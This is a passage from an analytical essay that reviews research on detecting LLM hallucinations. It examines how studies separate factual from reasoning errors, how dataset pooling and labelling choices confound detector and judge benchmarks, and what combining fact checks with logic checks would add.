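### Stable fallacies and unstable facts

Suppose a model gives the lungs argument every time someone asks whether whales are mammals. All its outputs have the same position, so their average does too, and the reasoning-driven part is zero. The whole distance between this argument and a sound one therefore counts as "data-driven", even though the argument's only fault is an invalid inference.

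The reverse can happen with a simple fact. A model asked when Albert Einstein died might answer 1945 half the time and 1965 the other half. If positions correspond to years, the average is 1955, which is correct, so the data-driven part of the error is zero and the reasoning-driven part of each wrong answer is ten years. But the model only recalled a date unreliably, without drawing any inference.

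| | Data-driven part | Reasoning-driven part | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lungs argument every time | the whole distance | 0 | reasoning |
| 1945 or 1965, equally often | 0 | 10 years | factual |

Sampling settings also affect whether an error is labeled data-driven or reasoning-driven. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated attempts should give the same output and every error counts as data-driven. At a higher temperature, the same model could produce the same faulty text, but part of the error would count as reasoning-driven. A reader can't tell which label applies from the answer alone, because the label depends on what else the model might have written.

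Zeng and colleagues' own examples show the mismatch. In one, John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he has $72 left. The model converts four weeks to 40 days, calculates 3 × 40 = 120, and answers $108. HalluGuard's data-driven signal rises slightly at the "40 days" mistake. The reasoning-driven share starts to grow at the multiplication and dominates by the final answer.

But the multiplication and the subtraction that follows are both correct. The model made one mistake, a false statement about the length of four weeks, and then reasoned correctly from it. REVEAL's annotators would mark the later steps as valid inferences, but HalluGuard's reasoning-driven share still grows because the mistake has spread through the answer.

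In the other example, the model summarizes a policy document of about 5,000 tokens, in which an exception to security audits applies only to certain types of log. The model merges two distant sections, overstates the exception, and finally invents a rule. Zeng and colleagues find that the reasoning-driven part dominates when the invented rule appears, even though an invented rule is a factual error.

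### What the authors could reply

Zeng and colleagues could answer that they classify errors by cause rather than form. In their conference slides, they point out that the same wrong answer can come from different mechanisms, and that treating all hallucinations alike makes it harder to see where to intervene. A model that always repeats the same fallacy presumably learned it in training, so calling the error data-driven is defensible.

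Sampling several answers and choosing the most common one can reduce unstable errors. It won't help with a stable error, which needs better training, a retrieved source or a different model. In the number-line example, averaging many outputs removes the scatter but leaves the average at 7.

The reply works only if "data-driven" means bias and "reasoning-driven" means instability. It doesn't support Zeng and colleagues' introductory claim that the reasoning-driven part captures logical missteps. A user who wants to know whether to look up a fact or reread an argument would still have to check both. HalluGuard also adds its terms into one number, so even a user who only wants to know whether an error is stable would have to look at the terms separately.

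On some tasks, the distinction between factual and reasoning errors may usually coincide with the one between bias and instability, because facts come from training and long arguments tend to be unstable. The correlations on SQuAD and MATH-500 are consistent with this. But models also recall rare facts inconsistently and repeat common fallacies reliably. To find out how often the distinctions coincide, researchers would need to sample each question many times and label the errors in every answer by type.

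### Counting the errors by type

Zeng and colleagues motivate the decomposition with counts of the two kinds of error. On Natural, they attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logical missteps and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, they attribute 98.1% of 1,985 wrong outputs to reasoning errors and 1.9% to factual errors.

The paper lists 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual errors for MATH-500, which is 20 short of the total of 1,985 outputs. The 19 may be a misprint for 39, which would complete the total and give shares of about 98.0% and 2.0%. Either way, nearly all the errors are reasoning errors.

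The paper doesn't explain who or what classified these errors. Its counts of "logical missteps" and "factual inaccuracies" use the ordinary distinction between reasoning and factual errors, which describes what is wrong with an answer. But the score is based on the distinction between instability and bias, which depends on whether the model would make the same mistake again. A high share of logical missteps on MATH-500 therefore doesn't show that most of the errors there are unstable.

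Zeng and colleagues conclude from the counts that hallucinations often combine both kinds of error, but the counts can't show how many answers contained both. The shares on each benchmark add up to 100%, so each error seems to have only one label. The 88.9% on Natural may also include errors of neither kind. Its tasks test whether a model follows instructions, and an answer that ignores an instruction can be true and logically sound. With only two categories, the labeller would have had to put such an answer in one of them.

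## Testing detectors on errors labelled by type

Song and colleagues used GSM8K for logical errors and TruthfulQA for factual ones, so they compared two datasets rather than two kinds of error. This can understate a real difference. For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of factual errors and 50% of reasoning errors in any dataset. If 90% of the errors in one dataset are factual, it will catch 77% of them. If 60% of the errors in another are reasoning errors, it will catch 62%. The true gap is 30 points, but comparing the datasets gives a gap of only 15.

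The comparison can also show a false difference if the datasets differ in something else, such as answer length. Labelling each error solves the first problem, because researchers can then count the two kinds separately, but it prevents false differences only if both kinds occur in similar answers.

### Six judges and five kinds of error

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests six judges on 9,852 items from six existing datasets. Five are decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The sixth, gpt-6-sol, is an ordinary language model from OpenAI. Each kind of error has its own yes/no task, with a prompt that tells the judge to ignore the other kinds.

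The table gives balanced accuracy as a percentage.

| Error | gpt-6-sol | pplx | jev | gpt-6-luna | clef | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 81.6 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 72.1 | 67.8 |
| Factual fabrication | 82.1 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 71.2 | 70.5 |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 75.8 |
| Logical inconsistency | 77.1 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 58.5 |
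| Instruction inconsistency | 78.9 | 71.1 | 61.8 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

A context inconsistency is a statement that conflicts with a supplied source or lacks support in it, so the first three rows all concern factual errors. Five of the six judges did worse on logical inconsistency than on any of those three types. The exception, gpt-6-luna, did worst on context inconsistency because it flagged 70% of the sound answers.

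The items come from data that other researchers had already annotated:

- FAVABench has answers from ChatGPT and Llama in which people marked the errors.
- HADTest has answers into which GPT-4o inserted one factual error, with two annotators checking the result.
- ContraDoc has news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction, about half of them altered to contradict themselves.
- ROSCOE has chains of reasoning that annotators marked for clear contradictions.

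RAGTruth supplies the context errors, and a sixth dataset, IF-RewardBench, supplies the instruction errors. A "sound" item lacks the kind of error being tested but may contain another kind. The total counts 1,392 answers twice because they appear in both the contradiction and fabrication tests.

### What pooling the datasets does

Liu and colleagues warn that they can't attribute differences between the rows to the type of error alone, because each type comes from different datasets. Their results for each dataset support this warning. All columns after the first four are percentages.

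| Error | Dataset | Faulty | Sound | gpt-6-sol, balanced accuracy | gpt-6-sol, missed | gpt-6-sol, false alarms | jev, balanced accuracy | jev, missed | jev, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | FAVABench | 224 | 153 | 67.3 | 17 | 48 | 66.6 | 38 | 29 |
| Contradiction | HADTest | 120 | 1,124 | 80.4 | 28 | 12 | 75.0 | 42 | 8 |
| Fabrication | FAVABench | 198 | 153 | 68.4 | 41 | 22 | 70.6 | 25 | 34 |
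| Fabrication | HADTest | 141 | 1,124 | 92.6 | 8 | 7 | 87.3 | 5 | 20 |
| Logical | ContraDoc | 449 | 442 | 77.7 | 31 | 13 | 68.5 | 49 | 14 |
| Logical | ROSCOE | 89 | 666 | 65.2 | 63 | 7 | 57.7 | 81 | 4 |

gpt-6-sol's scores on the two datasets of factual contradictions differ by 13 points, as do its scores on the two datasets of logical inconsistencies. The pooled gap between factual contradictions and logical inconsistencies is only 4.5 points. ContraDoc's logical errors were easier for gpt-6-sol to detect than FAVABench's factual ones.

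The pooled score for factual contradiction, 81.6, is higher than the score on either dataset alone. This can happen because most of the faulty answers come from FAVABench and most of the sound ones from HADTest. A judge that flagged every FAVABench answer and no HADTest answer would score 50% on each dataset, the same as guessing, but 76.6% on the pooled data, higher than three of the decision models. On the logical data, flagging everything in ContraDoc and nothing in ROSCOE would score 71.8%, higher than four of the decision models.

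No judge was that crude, but gpt-6-sol raised false alarms on 48% of the sound answers in FAVABench and only 12% of those in HADTest. Averaging each error type's scores across the two datasets avoids the problem. The gap between factual contradiction and logical inconsistency then shrinks to 2.4 points for gpt-6-sol and disappears for pplx, which averages about 71 on both, but is still about 8 points for jev. The evidence that logical errors are harder to detect is therefore much weaker than the pooled table suggests.

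Scores on contradiction and fabrication can be compared within one dataset, using the same sound answers for both. In HADTest, all six judges scored 12 to 18 points higher on fabrication than on contradiction, but in FAVABench there was no consistent difference. A difference found within one dataset may therefore not hold in another. Logical errors can't be compared with factual errors in this way here, because no dataset has labels for both.

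### Contradictions and invalid inferences

The logic prompt asks whether parts of a text are incompatible, including whether a conclusion conflicts with its own premises. Like Li and colleagues' formula, it tests for contradiction rather than invalid inference. The scores for "logical inconsistency" therefore cover only some reasoning errors. The lungs answer, for example, would pass both a perfect judge of facts and a perfect judge of contradictions.

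ROSCOE's annotators may have applied a broader standard than the one in the judge's prompt. Liu and colleagues note that the label also mentions incoherent reasoning, so some of the 89 faulty chains might contain bad inferences without a strict contradiction. A judge that followed the prompt would pass those chains and be scored as missing them, which could explain part of jev's 81% miss rate.

Results on ROSCOE also depend heavily on the source of the questions. On chains about school arithmetic, gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 84%. On the three sources that aren't arithmetic, it scored 61%, 53% and 48%, and jev scored between 49% and 52%.

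Most of the logical errors, 449 of 538, are in ContraDoc, whose texts aren't answers to questions at all. How the contradiction got into the text makes a great difference:

| Contradiction | Documents | gpt-6-sol caught | pplx caught | jev caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted as an extra sentence | 178 | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Made by replacing a sentence | 271 | 53% | 32% | 29% |

gpt-6-sol misses 31% of the contradictions in ContraDoc, but it would miss 7% if the dataset contained only insertions. When a language model contradicts itself by accident, it isn't making an insertion or the other kind of edit used in ContraDoc, so it's hard to know which miss rate better predicts performance on real answers.

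A low rate of false alarms can also be misleading when few items are faulty, because most of the flags may still be wrong. On ROSCOE, jev wrongly flagged only 4% of the sound chains, but that was about 27 chains, and it correctly flagged about 17 faulty ones. Roughly six in ten of its flags were therefore wrong, and the proportion for gpt-6-sol was similar.

### Asking a second judge

Liu and colleagues also tried cascades, in which a decision model passes its lowest-confidence items to another. On factual contradiction, this raised balanced accuracy from 78.9% for the best single decision model to 82.2%, or 81.7% when they chose the settings on separate data. On logical inconsistency, no cascade beat pplx alone.

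One likely reason is that judges make the same mistakes about logic. Among the logical items that pplx or gpt-6-sol got wrong, half were items that both got wrong, compared with only 13% for context inconsistency. Confidence scores are also little help in spotting errors, since gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its errors across all types.

The decision models' advantage is their low cost. All 9,852 verdicts cost about $31 with gpt-6-sol and 21 cents with pplx. Running separate prompts for facts and logic is therefore cheap, but a second decision model is a poor way to catch the contradictions the first one missed.

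### Changing one fault at a time

Another way to avoid confounding is to start with one sentence and introduce different faults into it. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) did this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, using questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One response, before any fault was added, was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They changed the number to create a factual error, and repeated the response several times with different numbers to make it incoherent. They also cut responses short, paired them with the wrong question, or added words such as "probably".

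They fed each text to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and computed three statistics from its internal state. Two of these start with a matrix that compares the model's representations of every pair of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response. If the matrix has stretching factors λ₁ to λₘ, one for each of m tokens, then

hidden score = (1/m) Σ log λᵢ

matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ ÷ (λ₁ + … + λₘ)

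The first two statistics measure how spread out the representations are. The third, the attention score, measures how much attention each token pays to itself. A higher value of any of the three is supposed to indicate hallucination. The table gives AUROC as a percentage for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects combined.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
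|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| Incoherence | 3 | 100 | 8 |
| Incompleteness | 83 | 39 | 83 |
| Wrong question | 94 | 81 | 96 |
| Expressed doubt | 69 | 59 | 66 |

Matrix entropy separated incoherent responses from sound ones perfectly. The hidden and attention scores did far worse than chance, almost always rating the incoherent response as safer. Reversing the hidden score would raise its result on incoherent responses from 3% to 97%, but lower its result on wrong numbers from 57% to 43%. No single threshold on this score can detect both faults, so adding it to a general hallucination detector could make the detector miss incoherence.

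It isn't certain that matrix entropy responds to contradiction, however. The incoherent responses are longer than the sound ones and the incomplete ones are shorter. On the multiplication questions, the results for these two faults are mirror images:

| Fault | Length | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | longer | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Incompleteness | shorter | 99 | 0 | 99 |

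One would expect this if the statistics mainly tracked length and repetition. The largest possible matrix entropy is log m, which rises with the number of tokens. Repeating a sentence also produces many similar representations, which makes some stretching factors small and lowers the hidden score. Repeating a correct answer several times would be a good test. If matrix entropy flagged that too, it would be detecting repetition.

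The faults also overlap. If a response gives two different products for 46 × 53, at least one is false, so every incoherent response also contains a factual error. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Yeats and colleagues give the best result from any layer of the model.

The same study shows that the subject of a question can greatly affect a detector. The hidden score detected wrong numbers with an AUROC of 92% on multiplication, 69% on dates and 53% on counting. With the three subjects mixed, the AUROC was 57%, because the score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

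To correct for this, they replaced the number in each response with six nearby ones and measured how many standard deviations the original score lay from the average of the six. On the mildest factual errors, the hidden score's AUROC rose from 56% to 96%. The method requires a program to find the answer in the text and generate plausible alternatives, which is easy for a number but harder for an argument.

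### The first error in a chain of reasoning

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled errors that models had made naturally. Fifteen language models wrote solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. For each of 3,595 solutions, three annotators identified the first faulty step, if any, and its error type. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their verdicts over two rounds. Sun and colleagues discarded solutions on which no two annotators agreed.

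Their categories need translating:

- A "knowledge-based error" relies on a false statement about the world.
- A "factual error" contradicts the problem, such as moving John from New York to London.
- A "logical error" is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information.
- A "computational error" is a mistake in arithmetic.

Knowledge-based and factual errors both count as factual errors in the sense used so far, and the other two types are reasoning errors. The logical category would include the lungs argument, which the contradiction labels in ContraDoc do not cover.

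Sun and colleagues compared ordinary language models with process reward models, which are trained to score individual reasoning steps, usually in mathematics. A model can find the first wrong step, flag a sound step before it, or pass over the wrong step. The table shows averages for the four best models of each kind. The columns for errors found show what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

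| First error | Step scorers, missed | Step scorers, too early | Step scorers, found | Language models, missed | Language models, too early | Language models, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 67.2% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 28.9% | 23.8% | 47.3% |
| Contradicts the problem | 51.2% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 54.1% |
| Computational | 54.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 36.3% | 27.9% | 35.8% |
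| Logical | 50.5% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 44.9% |

All four step scorers were weakest on knowledge errors. A model that has learned to check algebra won't necessarily have learned biology, so it makes sense to pair a step scorer with a separate fact check.

Language models missed computational errors most often on average, but this pattern is less consistent. It comes from two models, Kimi K2 with a miss rate of 54.7% and GPT-5.5 with 43.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed only 18.9% of computational errors, fewer than of any other type. Sun and colleagues also ran this test with the models' extended reasoning turned off, which probably makes arithmetic harder to check. On the benchmark as a whole, turning it on raised GPT-5.5's score from 50.1 to 58.9, though Gemini 3.8 Flash improved by less than a point. (The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and sound solutions.)

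A model can have a low miss rate simply because it flags a step before the actual error. GPT-5.5 missed 15.5% of knowledge errors and Gemini missed 32.9%, but GPT-5.5 flagged an earlier, sound step in 34.3% of the solutions containing these errors, compared with 18.4% for Gemini. Each found the actual error about half the time.

Error type and subject are confounded here too, although less completely than in the data from Liu and colleagues. Knowledge errors make up 43.5% of first errors in biology and 0% in four of the five logic collections. Computational errors make up 46.5% in chemistry. Logical errors range from 26% in biology to over 90% in three of the logic collections. Since every science subject contains all four types, comparing the types within biology or chemistry would remove much of the confounding.

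### Grouping tasks instead of labelling errors

Some researchers sort tasks into factual and logical groups. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) describe a small neural network that detects hallucinations from the probabilities a language model assigns to its 20 most likely candidates for each token. They tested it on ten groups of tasks from existing datasets, five for reasoning and five for general purposes, and report macro-F1 scores. Lettuce is a text classifier trained to find unsupported passages.

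| Reasoning tasks | HALT | Lettuce | General tasks | HALT | Lettuce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 76.8 | 24.2 | Chat | 60.2 | 41.5 |
| Code | 47.7 | 38.1 | Describing data | 72.9 | 83.4 |
| Commonsense | 56.7 | 41.1 | Question answering | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematical | 72.7 | 41.8 | Summarisation | 66.9 | 59.7 |
| Symbolic | 65.4 | 33.4 | World knowledge | 76.9 | 44.5 |

HALT averages 63.9 on the reasoning tasks and 70.2 on the general ones, while Lettuce falls from 61.3 on the general tasks to 35.7 on reasoning. These scores don't establish that HALT is much better at finding reasoning errors, because an answer labelled as a logical hallucination can also contain a factual error. In the paper's example, a model has to count the fruit in a list. It includes a carrot, which is a factual error, and then adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 and gets 11 instead of 10, which is a reasoning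 error. A detector that flagged only the carrot would get full credit for detecting a logical hallucination.

The share of faulty answers also varies between groups, from about 40% to 95% across the data. In the world knowledge test set it is 80%, so a detector that flagged every answer would score 44.5, the same as Lettuce. Shapiro and colleagues list world knowledge among the general tasks when they define the groups, but among the reasoning tasks when they describe where HALT does best. In the second passage, world knowledge replaces code, HALT's weakest group.

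### Labels for the cause of an error

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) labels errors by cause: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by something in the question, and unstable inference, in which small changes produce a different answer. In its example of distraction, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentions a record label linked to both men and rules out anyone who played with the All-Stars. Clapton did, but the model picks him anyway, perhaps because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

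The detector looks for this kind of distraction. It hides each keyword in turn and measures how much the model's preference between two answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. If the original answer was wrong, removing the distracting keyword should make the model prefer the right answer. If the original answer was right, the model should only become less certain. A trained classifier uses these changes to predict whether the answer is wrong.

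The table shows AUROC as a percentage. "Known facts" is the part of ScientistQA for which a separate test showed that the model had the necessary knowledge.

| Benchmark | Errors due to distraction | Keyword removal | Best internal-state detector | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA | 34.7% | 79.4 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| ScientistQA, known facts | 57.0% | 91.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 94.9 | 87.3 | 74.7 |
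| GSM8K | 47.1% | 74.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |
| DROP | 57.0% | 91.9 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

Tong and colleagues argue that different detectors suit different causes of error. The two rows for ScientistQA fit this idea, since keyword removal worked better where distraction was more common. The other rows fit it poorly, because keyword removal had its best result on TriviaQA, where distraction was rare, and its worst on GSM8K, where distraction caused nearly half the errors. They suggest that distraction in mathematics is spread over several steps, so removing one keyword has less effect. They also warn that the shares of errors from each cause aren't strictly comparable across benchmarks, because they assigned the labels differently on each one. Breaking down each detector's catches by cause would test the idea much more directly.

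There is better evidence that the detectors complement one another. On GSM8K, combining keyword removal with another kind of signal raised AUROC to 82.1%, which is 7.4 points above keyword removal alone but only 1.5 above the best single detector. Checking answers against outside evidence added little on GSM8K, where the fact-checking model MiniCheck reached no more than 55.8%, compared with 98.7% on ScientistQA when given the scientists' full profiles.

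Like HalluGuard's categories, these causes don't correspond to factual and reasoning errors. Wrong knowledge, for example, can include a wrong method of calculation.

### Altered facts and agents

A large benchmark with detailed labels can still provide little information about errors of logic. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaluCheck, which has about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts in English and Chinese. In one part, language models altered facts in real passages by moving an attribute to the wrong person or place, changing a number, or inventing a detail. Another part describes entities that don't exist. The third contains records of agents (language models that plan and use software tools) with errors inserted into the plan, the tool call or the interpretation of the result.

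The best accuracy in English was 84.9% on altered facts and 72.4% on agent records. Agent errors seem harder to detect, but the records are also longer and must be checked against earlier steps instead of world knowledge. None of the agent error categories is an invalid inference. The closest is the planning error, in which the agent makes up a premise and acts on it, but a made-up premise is a factual error.

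For invented entities, a judge may answer "uncertain", which earns half credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of them and scored 53.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for 12.2% and scored 93.9%. Neither ever accepted an invented entity as real, since half of 93.2 plus the remaining 6.8 is 53.4, and the same calculation gives Flash's 93.9. The 40-point difference between their scores therefore comes only from how often each answered "uncertain".

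### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give a general account of why such scores are hard to compare. A detector d reads a question x, an answer y and any evidence E, and the benchmark B supplies the correct label ℓ. The score is an average over the benchmark:

S(d; B) = average of μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)

Here Π converts the detector's output into the form that the benchmark requires, for instance by applying a threshold, and μ is the measure of success. Two scores are directly comparable only if their benchmarks have sufficiently similar answers, definitions of error, labels, units, conversions and measures. Belikova and Rykov show that the same marked passage scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending only on whether the benchmark counts characters, words, names or sentences.

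The results on logical errors show the same effect. GPT-5.5 missed 16.5% of the logical errors in LSR-Ben and gpt-6-sol missed 31% of those in ContraDoc, but these rates don't show which model judges logic better because the benchmarks test different things. LSR-Ben's errors are conclusions that don't follow, while ContraDoc's are contradictions. LSR-Ben also requires the detector to identify the exact step, while ContraDoc requires only a yes or no for the whole text. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early in another 44.0% of LSR-Ben's solutions with logical errors, so it found the right step in only 39.5%. If LSR-Ben had required only a yes or no for each solution, those early flags would have counted as correct, and the same outputs would have scored at least 83.5%.

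## How often factual and reasoning errors occur apart

A logic check is worth adding to a fact-checker only if it flags faulty answers that the fact-checker passes. These extra answers, as a share of all faulty answers, are its added catch:

added catch = share that at least one detector flags − share that the first detector flags

How many faulty answers a logic check catches that a fact check misses depends on how good the logic check is and on how many faulty answers contain a reasoning error but no factual error.

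### The added catch in 100 faulty answers

Suppose 60 of 100 faulty answers have only a factual error, 20 have only a reasoning error, and 20 have both. The fact-check finds 80% of factual errors, and the logic check finds 50% of reasoning errors. When an answer has both errors, the two checks succeed or fail independently.

| Fault | Answers | Fact-checker flags | Logic check flags | Both flag | Logic check adds |
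|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual only | 60 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The logic check flags 20 faulty answers, but the fact-checker has already flagged eight of them. Adding the logic check therefore raises the number caught from 64 to 76 out of 100. Even a perfect logic check would add only 24 to the fact-checker's 64.

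The logic check also adds false alarms. If the fact-checker and the logic check each wrongly flag 10% of sound answers, independently of each other, then using both wrongly flags 19%, compared with 10% for the fact-checker alone.

Among 100 faulty and 100 sound answers, adding the second detector catches 12 more faulty answers and raises nine more false alarms, which may be worthwhile. If only one answer in ten is faulty, there are 900 sound answers for every 100 faulty ones, and the same 12 catches come with 81 extra false alarms. Adding the second detector then lowers the share of flags that are correct from 42% to 31%. Counting an answer as faulty only when both detectors flag it would cut false alarms to 1% of sound answers, but it would catch only eight of the 100 faulty ones.

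A user willing to accept 19% false alarms could instead make the fact-checker stricter. That might catch some of the 16 factual errors it missed, but it wouldn't catch the errors in the 20 answers whose facts are all correct. The case for a logic check depends mostly on how many such answers there are.

### Counts from questions that require inference

By REVEAL's labels, the group makes up 27 of 802 faulty answers, or about 3%. HalluGuard's error counts can't show the group's size because they give each error only one label. *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger share.

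The program Drowzee collects facts from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, then uses rules of logic to derive new ones. For example, if one writer influenced another, the second was influenced by the first. Drowzee turned the results into 7,200 yes-or-no questions, plus 1,800 about the timing of events. Nine models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families had to answer and list the knowledge they used. They could reply "I don't know", which counted as correct. Their responses were faulty on 24.7–59.8% of the ordinary questions and 16.7–39.2% of those about timing.

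In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether the television series *Ben 10* aired in the first three years after 2000. Claude 3.5 correctly wrote that the series ran from 2005 to 2008, but wrongly concluded that this fell between 2001 and 2003.

On average, about half of the faulty responses to the ordinary questions had faulty inference and 42.0% had wrong knowledge. Depending on the model, 7.9% to 21.1% had both.

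These figures are not fully consistent. If the two averages exclude responses with both faults, the overlap is only about 8%, the bottom of its range. If they include those responses, the categories together cover only 71–84% of the errors. On either reading, roughly 30% to 50% of the faulty responses had a reasoning error alone, about nine to fifteen times the share in REVEAL. Part of the difference arises because Drowzee's questions are designed to require inference. REVEAL's annotators also counted every statement without full support as a factual fault, even if it was true.

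### How Drowzee sorts the errors

The method of sorting matters too. Drowzee's algorithm has four steps:

1. It breaks the model's reasoning into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. It builds a graph in which the subjects and objects are points and the relations are the lines between them. It builds another from the correct facts.
3. It compares the two sets of points, dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in both sets. It does the same for the lines.
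4. If only the lines score below 0.8, it records faulty inference. If only the points do, it records wrong knowledge. If both do, it records both.

This rule classifies a wrong relation as a reasoning error, but a relation can also be wrong because the model has a fact wrong. If a model writes that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature, which he hasn't, the person and the prize match the correct facts and only the relation differs. This would be classified as a reasoning error even though the model has drawn no inference.

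Extra information can also look like an error. If the correct facts contain two relations and the response includes both plus a third that is true but unnecessary, the score for the lines is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, and the response fails.

Li and colleagues also describe a different procedure, in which GPT-4 sorted the faulty responses and people reviewed a random 100 of them. GPT-4 had chosen the right category about 71% of the time. The gap between faulty inference and wrong knowledge is about eight percentage points, so GPT-4's mistakes could account for it if most of them shifted responses toward the same category. The paper's 99.6% figure comes from a sample of 270 responses and concerns whether a response is faulty, not which kind of fault it has.

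Some errors would be hard for anyone to classify as factual or reasoning errors. In one conversation, GPT-3.5 received a list of wildfires with most of the dates missing. When asked whether the first fire on the list had happened earliest, the model said yes, because that fire was listed first. Li and colleagues present this as wrong knowledge, but it could equally be described as a false assumption that the list was in date order, or as an invalid inference from the order of the list.

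### Faulty reasoning behind correct answers

Drowzee's categories cover only faulty responses, but reasoning can also go wrong on the way to a correct answer. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, used a panel of language model judges to look for such cases. Each judge independently reads a reasoning trace with numbered steps and lists the defects it finds, giving the steps involved and a severity of neutral, minor, major or fatal. The judges then debate their findings until they agree or stop making progress, and a moderator writes the final list.

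The researchers had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super attempt each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME 64 times, and a jury of four other models judged all 1,920 traces.

| Final answer | Traces | Defects per trace | Fatal defects per trace | Traces with a minor, major or fatal defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,536 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 505 (33%) |
| Wrong | 384 | 4.86 | 2.31 | 372 (97%) |

Two-thirds of the correct traces have no defect above neutral. The other third have about three each, which brings the average to 0.99. Of the 877 flagged traces, 505 (58%) still led to the right answer.

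The instructions to the jurors define a fatal defect as one that would teach a false general rule or fact to a model trained on the trace, whether or not it ruined the answer. A wrong formula is fatal even if the model that wrote it never uses it, while a single arithmetic mistake is normally only major.

The defects also can't be divided neatly into factual errors and reasoning errors. A language model grouped the 3,384 defects into categories, and the largest type under "logical reasoning", with 218 defects, is an incorrect claim about a mathematical fact. Only 61 defects are faulty logical inferences. Another 254 are truncated or incomplete solutions. A trace that breaks off before reaching an answer is bound to be marked wrong, so these 254 strengthen the link between defects and wrong answers without being evidence about facts or logic.

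In one trace, the model made a reasoning error but reached a true conclusion. It had to prove that there was only one way to match the members of two sets. It ruled out swaps between two members but ignored rearrangements of three or more, so the proof was incomplete. A fact-checker would still accept the conclusion, because there is only one matching.

Nobody checked these defects by hand, so the 33% may be too high. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition solutions with human-labelled steps, a jury of the same four models plus Nemotron was right on about 80% of the steps it flagged and missed a quarter of the faulty ones. On DeltaBench, another human-labelled set with long traces more like Nemotron's, a jury of three copies of a different model was right on only 17% of its flags. That figure rises to 44% when averaged over traces and excluding flags after the last section the annotators marked.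 If the AIME jury was no more precise than the DeltaBench jury, many of its flags on correct answers were false alarms.

### When the steps support a different answer

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested for a narrower fault in *Beg to Differ*, a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer. They removed the final answer from each trace and asked a judge model, Llama 4 Scout, to pick the multiple-choice option that the reasoning supported or call the reasoning inconclusive. They counted a mismatch when the judge's choice differed from the model's answer.

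They applied this test to about 66,600 answers from six models in six languages. Most of the answers were to questions about history, politics and global facts. Another model first translated the non-English answers into English. The table gives the lowest and highest mismatch rates among the six models, as percentages.

| Language | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
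| English | 0.9–3.1 | 0.6–2.0 | 3.4–12.9 |
| Spanish | 1.7–4.2 | 0.7–2.4 | 8.1–17.1 |
| Ukrainian | 2.3–4.9 | 0.7–1.9 | 9.0–20.6 |
| Arabic | 3.2–6.1 | 0.9–2.1 | 13.3–21.8 |
| Hindi | 3.2–8.0 | 1.0–2.7 | 11.6–27.0 |
| Korean | 8.5–13.3 | 6.3–8.9 | 18.0–28.1 |

In every language except Korean, fewer than 3% of correct answers had a mismatch. The jury flagged far more correct traces (33%), but the mismatch test checks only whether the steps point to the answer. The lungs argument would pass it because its steps clearly point to "whales are mammals", even though they don't prove it.

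The mismatch rates also depend on a judge of doubtful accuracy, which agreed with people on only 15 of 24 traces. If it made independent mistakes that often on ordinary traces, it could hardly have measured a mismatch rate as low as 1% in English. The 24 traces may have been unusually hard. Or the judge, which can probably answer many of the questions without the reasoning, may have chosen the correct option when the reasoning alone didn't support it. In that case, the true mismatch rate for correct answers is higher than the table suggests.

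The judge can also make the opposite mistake. In one published example, the reasoning rules out option A and supports option D, but the judge records A. Translation also introduces errors. A Spanish speaker found mistakes in two of 30 translated answers, or 7%, which is higher than any model's mismatch rate in Spanish. The high Korean rates could therefore come partly from the translations.

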